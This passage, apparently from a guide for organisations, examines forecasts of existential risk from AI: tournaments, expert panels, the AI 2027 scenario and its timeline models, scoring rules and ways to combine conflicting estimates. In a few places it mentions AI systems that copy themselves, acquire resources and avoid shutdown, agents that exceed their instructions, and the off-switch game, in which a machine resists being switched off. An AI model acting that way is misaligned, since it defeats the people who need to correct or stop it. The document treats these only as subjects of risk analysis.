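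Conditions hidden in a question's wording can instead raise the stated probability. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that, after the talk at Harvard University, the median answer rose to 70% among the 89 people who completed both surveys. The question was about the result of "unimpeded AI development", so respondents could leave out most of the ways governments or developers might prevent the disaster.

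### Disagreement that survives argument

The Forecasting Research Institute has twice tested whether people give different figures because they have heard different arguments, and found little support for this explanation both times.

The tournament ran from June to October 2022. It had 169 participants, according to Williams, who wrote up part of the results with the institute. Eighty were experts in AI or other large dangers, and 89 were superforecasters, people with a measured record of accurate forecasts on short-range questions. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) had explained beforehand, in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, that ordinary tournaments suit this subject badly because feedback comes too slowly and good short-term proxies for the outcome are hard to find. The organisers therefore rewarded participants for predicting one another's forecasts and for writing persuasive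 reasons.

The AI experts' median probability of human extinction by AI before 2100 was 3%, and the middle half of their answers ran from 0.25% to 12%. The superforecasters' median was 0.38%, and three-quarters of them said 1% or less. Grilo (2024) found in *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions* that seven of 163 forecasters put the risk at exactly zero. Zero is a stronger claim than one in a billion, because a forecaster who starts at zero cannot consistently raise the estimate, whatever the evidence.

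Few people changed their minds, even though the organisers paid for persuasion. The groups may have differed from the start in ways unrelated to knowledge. About 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19%. The people who best predicted others' forecasts gave lower estimates of the risk, which mildly supports the lower figures, but predicting what other people will say is a different skill from predicting a catastrophe. The superforecasters' records don't show which group is right either, because they cover short-range questions. The same is true of the 38 tournament questions, out of 172, whose answers are now known.

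Some participants blamed the format, in which they debated through written comments and could wait more than a week for a reply. In April and May 2023 the institute ran a more intensive project, which it describes in *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*. It brought together 22 people who disagreed about the danger, had them read new material, and put them in moderated discussions with the other side. The worried participants spent a median of 31 hours on the project, and the sceptics spent a median of 80 hours.

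The worried group lowered its estimate of an existential catastrophe by 2100 from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics raised theirs from 0.1% to 0.12%. Each group changed its estimate by a fifth, and the worried group's was still more than 160 times the sceptics'. "Existential" here meant extinction, or a collapse that kept humanity below a million people or the world economy below a trillion dollars for at least a million years. Permanent disempowerment alone would not count, so a wider definition might have produced higher estimates.

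Participants also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change their minds. One of the most important was whether METR or a similar organisation would find, before 2030, that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown without help. The sceptics said such a finding would make them more worried, and the worried participants said its absence would reassure them. When the researchers paired people from opposite sides, the average gap between them was 22.7 percentage points, and they expected that settling the best crux would close only 1.2 points of it.

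Most of the gap came from beliefs that no experiment will test before 2030. The sceptics expected human-level AI much later than the worried did, and many thought it would require not only software but also robots as skilled as people. The sceptics also thought extraordinary evidence was needed to show that AI will destroy a species that has survived for hundreds of thousands of years, while the worried thought it was needed to show that people will go on living safely alongside something smarter than themselves.

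The Forecasting Research Institute's full report covers only these 22 people, whom the institute chose because they disagreed. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, 2025) is the later, peer-reviewed version. A study this small can't show how the whole profession would behave, but it gives any board reason to doubt that it can settle its own probability by inviting two experts to debate for an afternoon.

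### What the 2026 panel adds

The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026 it asked them about catastrophe, using the usual threshold of 10% of humanity dying. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the median expert's estimates for a catastrophe caused by AI under two assumptions about progress up to 2030. Under slow progress, AI is a capable assistant to human workers, and under rapid progress it matches or beats the best people at mental and physical work.

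| Catastrophe caused by AI by | If progress to 2030 is slow | If progress to 2030 is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

This form separates disagreement about the speed of progress from disagreement about the danger. Suppose two board members accept the figures for 2100 and, for simplicity, consider only these two scenarios. One gives rapid progress a 25% chance and so puts the overall risk at 4%. The other gives it 75% and gets 8%. They disagree only about speed, which they can check against events within a few years. If they also disagreed about the 10% risk under rapid progress, learning how fast progress was would not resolve their disagreement.

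Even with rapid progress, the median expert puts only a tenth of the century's risk before 2030, and half of it after 2050. A company planning for the next four years should use the 1% risk before 2030 rather than the 10% risk for the whole century.

The table doesn't show that slowing AI down would cut the risk to a fifth, because a world with slow progress might differ in other ways. For example, governments might already have intervened. Speed itself could still matter, since the panel's optimists and pessimists agreed in their written reasons that faster progress leaves policy and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a smaller disaster would prompt protective rules before a larger one could kill 10% of humanity.

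In the rapid scenario, the median expert put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 15%, and attributed about two-thirds of their own total to AI. With slow progress, the share attributed to AI was about 30%.

For insurers, banks and hospitals, the panel's forecasts of harm events are more useful. The institute asked how likely it was that an event driven by AI would kill at least 50 people or do at least $100 billion of damage before the end of 2050. The median expert gave this a 62% chance, the median superforecaster 70% and the public 35%. Superforecasters were slightly more worried than experts about such an event, although in 2022 they had been much less worried than experts about extinction.

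Both groups gave a one-in-four chance that such an event, if it happens, comes by 2031, and an even chance that it comes by 2035. Multiplying these chances by the experts' probability that it happens at all gives roughly 16% by 2031 and 31% by 2035. The panel most often expected the cause to be a cyberattack or an error that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, followed by military systems. Experts expected the cybercrime losses reported to the FBI, nearly $21 billion in 2025, to reach $46 billion in 2031 if AI progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid. All these answers predate the attack on Hugging Face in July.

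*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, published in November 2025, criticised the scenarios in an earlier round of the panel. Even in the slowest scenario, by 2030 AI handles about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an expert eight hours, and robots make coffee in some homes. The survey offered no scenario in which progress stalled, and the label "slow" may have led respondents to regard a lot of progress as the minimum.

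One of the survey's authors replied that people chose the best-matching scenario, so "slow" also covered anything slower. The same author said some panellists thought the slow scenario had already arrived. The programming part looks less demanding now that METR has measured a 12-hour time horizon, although the household robots still look ambitious. If the 2026 scenarios set a similar minimum, the 2% applies to a world with considerable progress, and the panel has no separate figure for stagnation.

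Another complaint, taken up by titotal, led the institute to change its wording. The institute had asked what percentage of panellists would choose each scenario at the end of 2030, and had presented the average answer for rapid progress, 23%, as the probability of that scenario. But a forecast that a candidate will win 55% of the vote doesn't give the candidate a 55% chance of winning. The mistake doesn't affect the catastrophe estimates, for which the institute asked about likelihood, but it makes the 23% unsuitable for combining the two columns of the table.

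### Observations that should change an estimate

Anyone who puts the chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 10% should also expect some things to happen sooner, and those expectations can turn out to be wrong. This partly answers sceptics' common objection that the claim of existential risk is unfalsifiable because its supporters can always say the disaster is still to come, though nothing short of the outcome itself could prove the 10% estimate wrong.

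If seeing something would raise a person's estimate, not seeing it must lower the estimate at least a little. Today's estimate must equal the average of the estimates the person might hold later, weighted by how likely each is. Hickman gives an example in which AI helps someone shut down the US power grid for a day. A worried person starts with a 10% probability of catastrophe, thinks the attack is 80% likely to happen by a set deadline, and would rise to 10.2% if it did. If the deadline passes without an attack, that person's estimate must fall to 9.2%.

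Hickman's sceptic fails the same test. This person puts the probability of catastrophe at one in a million but would raise it to one in a thousand after the attack, which they think is only 1% likely. A 1% chance of holding a one-in-a-thousand estimate already contributes one in 100,000, ten times the starting figure. To be consistent, the sceptic could rise to at most one in 10,000. If someone claims a tiny p(doom) but names a fairly plausible event that would make them take the danger seriously, their p(doom) is higher than they think.

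The table suggests observations for each of the four links in the argument.

| Link | Should raise an estimate | Should lower it |
|---|---|---|
| Very capable systems | Expert reviewers accept open-ended research that AI did alone | Scores on new, longer tasks stop rising for years despite heavy investment |
| Unintended aims or misuse | Newer models exceed their instructions more often in an unchanged test | Attempts become rarer while skill increases |
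| Gaining power | An evaluator finds that a system can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | Capable systems keep failing at this in realistic tests |
| Failure to stop them | Similar incidents recur after developers say they have fixed the cause | Staff find and stop every copy quickly in surprise drills; limits on risky systems work in practice |

The Hugging Face attack should have raised most people's estimates somewhat, though people who already expected such incidents had less reason to change theirs. It did not settle the key question about copying and shutdown, because breaking into other people's computers is only part of it.

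The objection that such probabilities can't be falsified still has some merit. If the best crux would close only 1.2 points of a 22.7-point gap, most of the difference between a worried expert and a sceptic comes from assumptions that evidence from this decade will barely change. An organisation can ask both which part of their estimate could change by 2030, and give that part more weight in its plans.

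### Questions to put to a stated probability

- **What would have to happen?** The panel's 10% is for a catastrophe, so it can't be compared directly with a figure for extinction or for permanent loss of power.
- **By when?** The same experts gave 1% for 2030 and 10% for 2100 under the same assumption.
- **What does the figure assume?** Common assumptions include rapid progress, the existence of AGI and development that nobody impedes. If the speaker thinks an assumption might be false, the unconditional figure will be different.
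- **How did someone ask for it?** It helps to ask the same person again in odds as well as percentages. If the answers differ by a factor of 100, neither is firm enough to use in a calculation.
- **Whose figure is it?** For a group, find out who chose the members and how many dropped out. Also ask for the middle half of the answers, since a median of 3% can conceal both 0.25% and 12%.
- **Which step matters most?** Someone who multiplied several steps should be able to say which one they are least sure of, and what happens to the total if that step is half as likely.
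- **What would raise it, and what would lower it?** The speaker should name at least one observation of each kind, with a date. A person who can name only one kind is probably defending a position.
- **Would a figure ten times smaller change the decision?** If a bank would rehearse a shutdown of its AI agents at 1% as well as at 10%, it can stop arguing about the number and schedule the rehearsal.

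## Checking near-term forecasts against what happened

Anyone can check a forecast about next year once the year is over. Sceptics and worried people have both made many such forecasts, and each side tends to remember the other's mistakes. To compare them fairly, an organisation needs to score everyone's forecasts by the same rule and record the mistakes on both sides.

### How to score a forecast

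The most common scoring rule is the Brier score, which is the square of the gap between a stated probability and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster's overall score is the average across questions, and lower is better.

Suppose two people forecast an event that then happens. The one who said 14% scores (1 - 0.14)² = 0.74, and the one who said 60% scores (1 - 0.6)² = 0.16. If the event had not happened, they would have scored 0.02 and 0.36. Someone who answers 50% to every question always scores 0.25.

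A few questions can't show who is the better forecaster. An event with a true chance of 14% still happens about one time in seven, and when it does, a forecaster who said 14% scores worse than one who said 60%. Over five such questions, someone who always said 60% would still beat the accurate forecaster about 15% of the time. Over twenty, the chance falls below 1%, but only if the questions are unrelated. Questions about AI rarely are, because one improvement in language models can raise scores on a dozen benchmarks at once. Four correct forecasts about benchmarks may therefore be no more evidence of skill than one.

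### Progress that beat the forecasts

By mid-2025, 38 of the questions in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament had answers. The table gives the Institute's figures for the probability each group assigned to the actual outcome of four questions about AI.

| Result | Superforecasters | Subject experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exams in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
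| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If we treat these as yes-or-no forecasts, the average Brier scores are about 0.82 for the superforecasters and 0.58 for the experts. This conversion penalises both groups, because people had spread their probabilities over many possible scores or years. Both groups underestimated AI, the superforecasters by more.

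The same people were too optimistic about climate technology. The experts' median forecast for the 2024 price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 a kilogram, and the superforecasters' was $4.50, but the actual price was $7.50. Both groups' forecasts of how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air were also at least 30 times the actual amount. So general caution about new technology doesn't explain the mistakes about AI.

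The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions. Both did far better than educated members of the public. But individual participants failed to beat either of two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. The median of all participants' forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's, though it still showed no sign of beating the trend line. A manager who receives an elaborate forecast should therefore compare it with a straight-line projection of the past data.

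The institute's newer panel seems to have the same problem. In 2026 the institute said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

### Predictions that AI failed to meet

People who expected fast AI progress have made wrong forecasts too. *2025 in AI predictions*, a collection of graded forecasts, includes Elon Musk's prediction that AI would probably be smarter than any single human by 2025, and marks it as mostly false. Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's "o-series" models would solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, during 2025. None did, so his Brier score for that forecast is 0.36. According to Dwarkesh Patel, a model had solved one by late 2026. McLau's score would be the same if no model ever had, which is a good reason to ask forecasters for a range of dates.

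The best-known forecast of fast AI progress is "AI 2027", which the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published in April 2025. In its story, a fictional company fully automates its programming and then builds superintelligence, all during 2027. In early 2026, the group graded the story's specific predictions for 2025. For each quantity, it compared the speed of real progress with the speed in the story. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) puts the overall pace at about 65% of the forecast.

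The parts of that figure differ a lot:

- The story had the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. It reached 74.5%, less than a fifth of the predicted gain.
- OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion.
- OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion by October 2025, but the story had the leading company reaching it in June.
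- The leading American companies were at most about two months apart, when the story had given the leader an advantage of three to nine months.

The authors graded their own predictions, which is a reason for caution, though they chose a less favourable average. The mean across individual predictions would have been 75%, and the median 84%. They rejected those figures because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which would have dominated the result.

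Deciding what the forecast had been was sometimes harder than measuring progress. METR's 80% time horizon for coding grew at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the group's model that matched the story's dates, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the line on the group's published graph, because the graph contained an error. One of the graders wrote in a comment on Second Thoughts, a blog about AI, that the mark for how much AI speeds up research software was low mainly because the group had revised its view of how much AI was already helping in early 2025, and less because of growth since then.

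It is also unclear whether *AI 2027* was a forecast at all. Eli Lifland, one of its authors, says in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that its dates were close to lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. By publication, the dates were earlier than the authors' medians. The authors can therefore fairly say that a slower 2025 did not refute them, but anyone who planned around 2027 because of the title was using a date the authors thought was probably too early.

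### The dispute over the model behind the story

"AI 2027" supports its dates with a computer model. *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, by the computational physicist titotal (2025), examines that model in detail. Much of the criticism concerns the model's assumption that growth in the time horizon might be "superexponential", with each doubling taking less time than the one before.

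The assumption that each doubling takes less time than the last can determine the forecast almost by itself. If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time, infinitely many doublings take 40 months in total. The curve therefore reaches infinitely long tasks after 40 months, whether today's systems can handle tasks of 15 minutes or 15 hours. The forecast would look as if it were based on data, although the data about current ability would hardly affect it.

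Lifland released an improved model in June 2025. titotal thought it answered some of the objections but left most unanswered. Lifland replied that the model was still the "least bad" available, and that publishing it let other people see the reasoning and improve on it. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* adds that titotal sometimes demands too close a fit to past data. But another critic pointed out that a formal model can be worse than none, and gave the example of the economist Paul Samuelson, who forecast that the Soviet economy would overtake the American one.

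The group had a good reason to publish the model, but that doesn't make the dates reliable enough for a company to plan around. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), which examined the group's next model, supports titotal's main point. That model has 33 parameters, and changing the one that controls superexponential growth could move the date for automated programming from 2028 to 2049.

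The AI Futures Project has since reduced its reliance on time horizons, partly because people disagree so strongly about this assumption. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, prefer to use "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. Their simplest version needs three numbers, for which Kokotajlo's estimates in August 2026 were:

1. AI makes programmers 2 times as fast today, a gain of 1.
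2. The gain doubles every five months.
3. An "automated coder" arrives when programmers are 20 times as fast, a gain of 19. At that point the leading company would rather dismiss its human programmers than stop using AI for programming.

Going from 1 to 19 takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives May 2028. The method is simple, but the date depends heavily on the estimates of today's speed and the doubling time. If programmers are now only 1.2 times as fast, the top of the range in a METR study, the date moves to spring 2029. If they are already four times as fast, as Anthropic's staff reported in April, it moves to autumn 2027. If Kokotajlo is right about today's speed but the gain takes ten months to double, automated coders arrive in early 2030.

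### How the record changed in November 2026

By August, the group judged that events were moving at 70% to 90% of the pace in "AI 2027". In a report published on 5 November, METR estimated that Anthropic's pace had about doubled, with AI causing perhaps 80% of the acceleration. From this, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone was making progress about 1.7 times as fast as before. On that measure, events were five months ahead of the scenario.

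This was a bad miss for the group's own model. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version had given less than a 4% chance to an effect that large by November. If the estimate is right, a forecast of 4% scores 0.92, close to the worst possible score of 1. The miss is a reason for less confidence in the model's next dates, whether early or late, because it shows the model was poor at predicting what it was built to predict. People who worry about AI may also read the surprise as vindication, because progress was faster than expected.

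The estimate may also be wrong. Lorica notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that METR's figure for the overall acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks. The figure falls to 1.4 if METR includes other companies' models. If AI caused 80% of a 1.4-fold acceleration, its contribution would be about 1.3-fold, which would have been much less surprising. Outsiders can't settle the matter because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

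OpenAI published richer data about its own research later in November. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), a measure similar to METR's showed only a small increase in OpenAI's rate of progress. The two companies may differ, or one of the measurements may be misleading, so a board should not treat "twice as fast" as a fact about the whole industry.

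After the METR report, Lifland and his co-authors all came to expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027. This is a system so good at research that a company would rather rely on it alone than on a team of the best human researchers without AI. Lifland's median had been around 2030. Zvi thinks the change is in the right direction but too large, and puts the chance of such a system in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

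### Why the dates are so far apart

In August, the AI Futures update gave these dates from its three authors for an automated coder, assuming that companies go as fast as technically feasible.

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

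Their medians are just over two years apart, but Lifland's range covers more than four decades. Reporting only "January 2030" leaves out most of Lifland's forecast, including a one-in-ten chance that it takes until 2070 or longer.

Median forecasts also change. Kokotajlo's moved from late 2029 at the start of 2026 to mid-2028 in April, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). During 2025, the group's forecasts had moved later. Forecasts should change with new evidence, but an organisation that rewrote its strategy after each change would have done so several times in two years.

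Different definitions explain some of the spread in forecasts. In July 2026, Metaculus showed a median forecast of August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the "first general AI system". The two groups of forecasters were similar in size and used the same website, so the gap of about four years probably comes mostly from the questions' different requirements. An automated coder is a narrower milestone still, because it doesn't have to do other work, such as running a law firm.

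The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives much later dates. Its median expert expects AGI in 2050 and its median superforecaster in 2047. It uses a demanding definition of AGI, under which AI must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. Both dates are conditional on most panellists agreeing before 2100 that AGI exists, and the median expert gave that only an 80% chance. Combining the expert's two answers gives roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, so the unconditional median would be later than 2050.

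Definitions can't explain the whole gap between the panel and the AI Futures Project. Lifland and colleagues also give a 35% to 65% chance that a system able to beat top human experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028. That is a higher bar than the panel's AGI. The panel answered in April and May, before METR's report, and did not have to assume that nobody slows development. Even so, Lifland and colleagues give about an even chance, within roughly a year, to something the panel's median expert thinks is less likely than not by the middle of the century. The two groups expect different things to happen, and events should make their disagreement easier to judge by the end of 2027.

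### What accuracy about benchmarks says about catastrophe

The Forecasting Research Institute compared tournament participants' accuracy on the short-range questions with their estimates of several long-term risks. All the correlations were close to zero, and none was statistically significant. An organisation therefore cannot simply adopt the risk estimate of people who predict AI's progress well, because the tournament did not show that they agree on one.

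The test was weak, however. The short-range questions also covered bioweapons and energy, so a forecaster could score well by being right about hydrogen. Many answers depended on slow trends continuing or on rare events not happening, which most people can predict. On the four AI questions above, the experts did better than the superforecasters, and the AI experts had also given a higher probability of extinction by AI. This slightly favours the worried side, but the two groups differed in many other ways.

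There is a more basic reason not to expect a strong connection. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* points out that two people can expect the same benchmark scores and still disagree about when AGI will arrive, because one of them thinks benchmarks are a poor guide to it. Catastrophe is a further step beyond AGI, and high scores bear directly on only the first of the four links in the argument for existential risk. A good record of forecasting benchmarks is therefore a reason to trust someone's next forecast of what AI will be able to do, but their opinion about extinction needs separate support.

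Forecasts of incidents would test the later links better, particularly forecasts of how often agents exceed their instructions or how long developers take to stop them. The tournament's next answers arrive in 2030, and some will still be uninformative. For example, one question is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, known for his work on superintelligence, will say by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. Both groups will score badly if he does, at 0.98 and 0.83. Otherwise, both will score below 0.01, and the question will hardly distinguish between them.

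### A checklist for the next forecast

Many forecasts can't be scored because nobody has said what would make them wrong. Anthropic has predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives the company some credit for making a prediction, but has to define it more precisely before testing it, and says it is unlikely to come true. Sceptics also make vague forecasts. *My AI Predictions for 2027* predicts that by the end of that year "nothing particularly scary happens" and AI is "still not meaningfully self-improving". After METR's report, people could already argue about whether the second prediction has failed.

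Warnings can be just as hard to check. Mother Jones reports that Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, said there was "a reasonable chance" of a disaster within six months that kills very large numbers of people, or of the government's overthrow. He gave a time frame but no numerical probability, so six months without either event would not show whether he had been wrong.

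A forecast's conditions can also keep it from being counted as wrong. The AI Futures forecast for 2027 assumes no "substantial deliberate slowdown". Anthropic has already delayed its next training run by at least six weeks. It would be better for readers to decide now whether that delay counts as such a slowdown, before they know whether the forecast was right.

| Check | A forecast that fails it | What to ask for |
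|---|---|---|
| Definition | "AGI is coming" | Which tasks, how well, and who decides whether a system has done them |
| Date | "Soon" | A calendar date with a probability attached |
| Range | "2030" | The dates by which the forecaster sees a 10% and a 90% chance |
| Conditions | "Unless companies slow down" | A list, written today, of the events that would cancel the forecast |
| Past record | One famous success | Every dated forecast on similar questions, with the misses, compared with a simple trend line |
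| What would count as a miss | "Nothing scary will happen" | An observation after which the forecaster would admit to being wrong |

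## Making the decision while experts disagree

An organisation can check every forecast carefully and still face experts whose estimates of the danger differ by a factor of more than a hundred. It has to decide anyway, and it can often do so without finding out who is right. This procedure puts the cheapest steps early:

1. Ask whether the choice depends on the disagreement.
2. If it does, weigh the experts.
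3. Combine their estimates only if the decision needs a single number.
4. Compare the options across several futures.
5. Set triggers and a review date.

### Whether the choice depends on the disagreement

Managers can start by writing down what they would do if the sceptics were right and what they would do if the worried researchers were right. If the answers match, the disagreement about existential risk doesn't affect the decision. For example, a hospital that lets an AI agent draft discharge letters should keep a list of every system the agent can change either way, because ordinary software faults are enough to justify one.

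If the answers differ, managers need to find the part of the disagreement that affects their decision, which is usually small. Suppose the hospital must choose between a one-year and a five-year contract. The choice depends on how quickly rival products will improve and whether the supplier might withdraw its model. The probability of extinction doesn't affect the choice, so the hospital can ignore most of what the two camps argue about.

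Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013), in *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, recommend running the analysis "backward". People start from the options and ask what they would have to believe to prefer one to another, instead of first agreeing on a forecast and then choosing the best option for it. If they all hold that belief, or none of them do, they can stop the analysis there.

### Weighing the experts

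Sometimes the choice depends on which experts are right, and the people making it have no technical training. In *Experts*, the philosopher Goldman (2001) discusses five kinds of evidence a layperson can use: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, credentials, interests and track records.

Laypeople find experts' arguments hard to use because they can't check most of the premises, but Goldman thinks they can still learn something from how the exchange goes. If one expert rebuts every point the other makes and the other rebuts none in return, that suggests, but doesn't prove, that the first knows more. Speed and fluency are much weaker signs, since people can train for them. A manager can reduce their effect by asking each side for a written answer to the other's best point. For example, a sceptic who says a machine would need a survival instinct to resist shutdown should be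 able to answer the off-switch game, in which overconfidence is enough to make a machine resist. A worried researcher should be able to answer Narayanan and Kapoor's point that organisations test systems on minor tasks before trusting them with important ones.

Counting the experts who agree on a claim can be misleading. When one expert believes a claim and a colleague then agrees, the colleague's agreement is extra evidence only if it is more likely when the claim is true than when it is false. If the colleague agrees 80% of the time when the expert is right and 40% of the time when the expert is wrong, the agreement doubles the odds that the claim is true. If the colleague agrees 80% of the time either way, the agreement adds nothing, and a thousand more colleagues like that would add nothing either. Goldman's extreme case is a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru says. Each follower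 is as accurate as the guru, but someone who has already heard the guru learns nothing from them.

In November 2026, after METR estimated that Anthropic's pace had about doubled, several forecasters moved their dates for very capable AI earlier. A board that treats their forecasts as independent evidence is mostly counting one assessment of one company several times. The forecasters add evidence if they examined METR's method and would have rejected a bad estimate, as Zvi did in part when he judged that others had moved their dates too far. The same caution applies to ten executives who doubt the danger because they all read the same essay.

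An organisation can use credentials to rule out people who know little about AI, but not to choose between the leading figures. LeCun shared a Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, who both signed the extinction statement that he rejects. An award for work on neural networks is also better evidence of someone's judgement about what AI systems will be able to do than about whether governments could stop one.

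To show why experts' interests matter, Goldman cites a 1999 study of research into new cancer drugs. Studies with non-profit funding reached unfavourable conclusions 38% of the time, compared with 5% for studies with drug-company funding. Companies may have chosen more promising drugs to study, so the gap doesn't prove that money changed the conclusions, but a reader would be unwise to ignore it. A bias shared by a whole field is harder to detect, because the field's members will confirm one another's opinions. Both camps have this problem, because people tend to choose work that fits what they already think of AI.

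Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence, because anyone may later be able to check a claim that only experts can judge today. Few people can work out whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but everyone there that day will be able to see whether it happens. Short-range AI forecasts can be checked in the same way, but claims about extinction can't. Forecasters' accuracy on short-range questions has also shown no clear connection with their estimates of long-term risk.

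These tests can therefore help an organisation decide whom to ask about each question, but they will rarely identify one expert to follow on everything. For example, it could ask a forecaster with a good record on benchmarks about the speed of AI progress, and someone who has contained a real attack about shutting down an AI system. However, *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* expresses doubt that laypeople can reliably reach a better justified judgement by choosing between experts in this way. If this is right, organisations have even more reason to look for options that don't require them to choose.

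### Whether to meet in the middle

Philosophers are divided over how two equally well-informed people should respond when they find that they disagree. In an example by David Christensen, two friends who are both usually reliable at arithmetic work out what each of them owes for a restaurant meal. One gets $43 and the other gets $45. According to the conciliatory view, each should become less confident in their answer, since neither has any special reason to think the other made the mistake.

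Critics of the conciliatory view reply that the friend who did the sum correctly has better grounds for the answer and shouldn't abandon it because someone else made a mistake. They add that the view seems to undermine itself, because many able philosophers reject it, so by its own rule its supporters should lose confidence in it. Justin (2025), in *More Hope for Conciliationism*, defends the view but acknowledges that the criticism has been severe enough for someone to have written the view's "obituary".

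The conciliatory view of disagreement holds that people should become less confident when their equals disagree with them. Neither this view nor the opposing one implies that a board should take a position halfway between a sceptic and a worried researcher. Most board members are not the equals of either expert on this subject. Two friends who disagree about their shares of a restaurant bill can also tell from past bills that they are equally reliable, whereas nobody has a record of predicting AI takeovers. The conciliatory view applies better to two directors who have read the same papers and reached different conclusions, and each of them should probably become less confident.

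### Combining estimates into one number

Some decisions, such as a regulator's comparison of costs and benefits, need a single probability. The two groups in the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial project, for example, began at 25% and 0.1%, and the simple average of those figures is 12.6%.

The main alternative is the geometric mean of the odds. A probability of 25% means odds of 1 to 3, or 0.333, and 0.1% means odds of 1 to 999, or about 0.001. Multiplying these odds and taking the square root gives 0.0183, which converts back to a probability of 1.8%. The choice of rule therefore changes the answer by a factor of seven.

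If exactly one of two probability estimates is correct and nobody can tell which, their average is the fair price for a bet. *Average probabilities, not log odds* gives the example of one expert who says 1% and another who says 10%, when the person asking has no idea whom to trust. Averaging the probabilities gives 5.5%, while averaging the log odds gives 3.2%.

The odds rule responds better to very low estimates. If the sceptics had said 0.01% instead of 0.1%, the average would have stayed at about 12.5%, but the odds rule would have fallen from 1.8% to 0.6%. If they had good evidence for the lower figure, the average would barely reflect it. The odds rule was also slightly more accurate on about 850 Metaculus questions with known answers, with a Brier score of 0.130 compared with 0.138 for the average. But giving more weight to recent forecasts improved the scores more than changing the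 rule did, and none of those questions resembled an AI takeover.

Another argument for the odds rule is that it gives the same answer whether someone combines the estimates before or after accounting for new evidence. Suppose something happens that both groups consider three times as likely if a catastrophe is coming. Each group triples its odds, so 25% becomes 50% and 0.1% becomes 0.3%. The odds rule then gives 5.2% in either order. The average gives 25.1% if the groups update their estimates first, but 30.1% if someone combines them first and then applies the evidence. The two averages differ because the groups' weights stay fixed at 50%. The worried group had thought the event more likely, so it deserves more weight afterwards, and raising its weight to 60% gives 30.1% in both cases.

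The odds rule has its own serious defect, because a single probability of zero makes the combined figure zero, whatever everyone else thinks. A few forecasters in the 2022 tournament gave zero.

The average is probably the better default for the dispute about existential risk, because the two groups have incompatible pictures of the world and at least one must be badly wrong. The odds rule is better suited to a panel whose members have similar information and differ mainly because each makes small errors. Neither rule can estimate what the profession thinks from the figures of people chosen for their disagreement. It is safest to work through the decision with both 12.6% (the average) and 1.8% (the odds rule), and to choose between the rules only if the results differ.

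### A worked example

A hypothetical insurance broker must decide how to use AI agents over the next three years. It can deploy them freely, deploy them with restricted permissions while keeping staff trained to do the work by hand, or freeze adoption. Its managers estimate each option's total cost, including lost productivity, security, and damage from misbehaving agents and from criminals who use AI. A freeze is still expensive if AI progresses rapidly, because criminals would attack the firm anyway and competitors would take its customers.

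An option's regret is how much worse it turns out than the best option in the same future. If progress is slow, free deployment is cheapest at £0.5 million. Restricted deployment costs £1.2 million, so its regret is £0.7 million. The figures in the table are in millions of pounds.

| Option | Cost if slow | Cost if rapid | Regret if slow | Regret if rapid | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
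| Deploy freely | 0.5 | 12 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Restrict permissions, keep a manual fallback | 1.2 | 4 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 |
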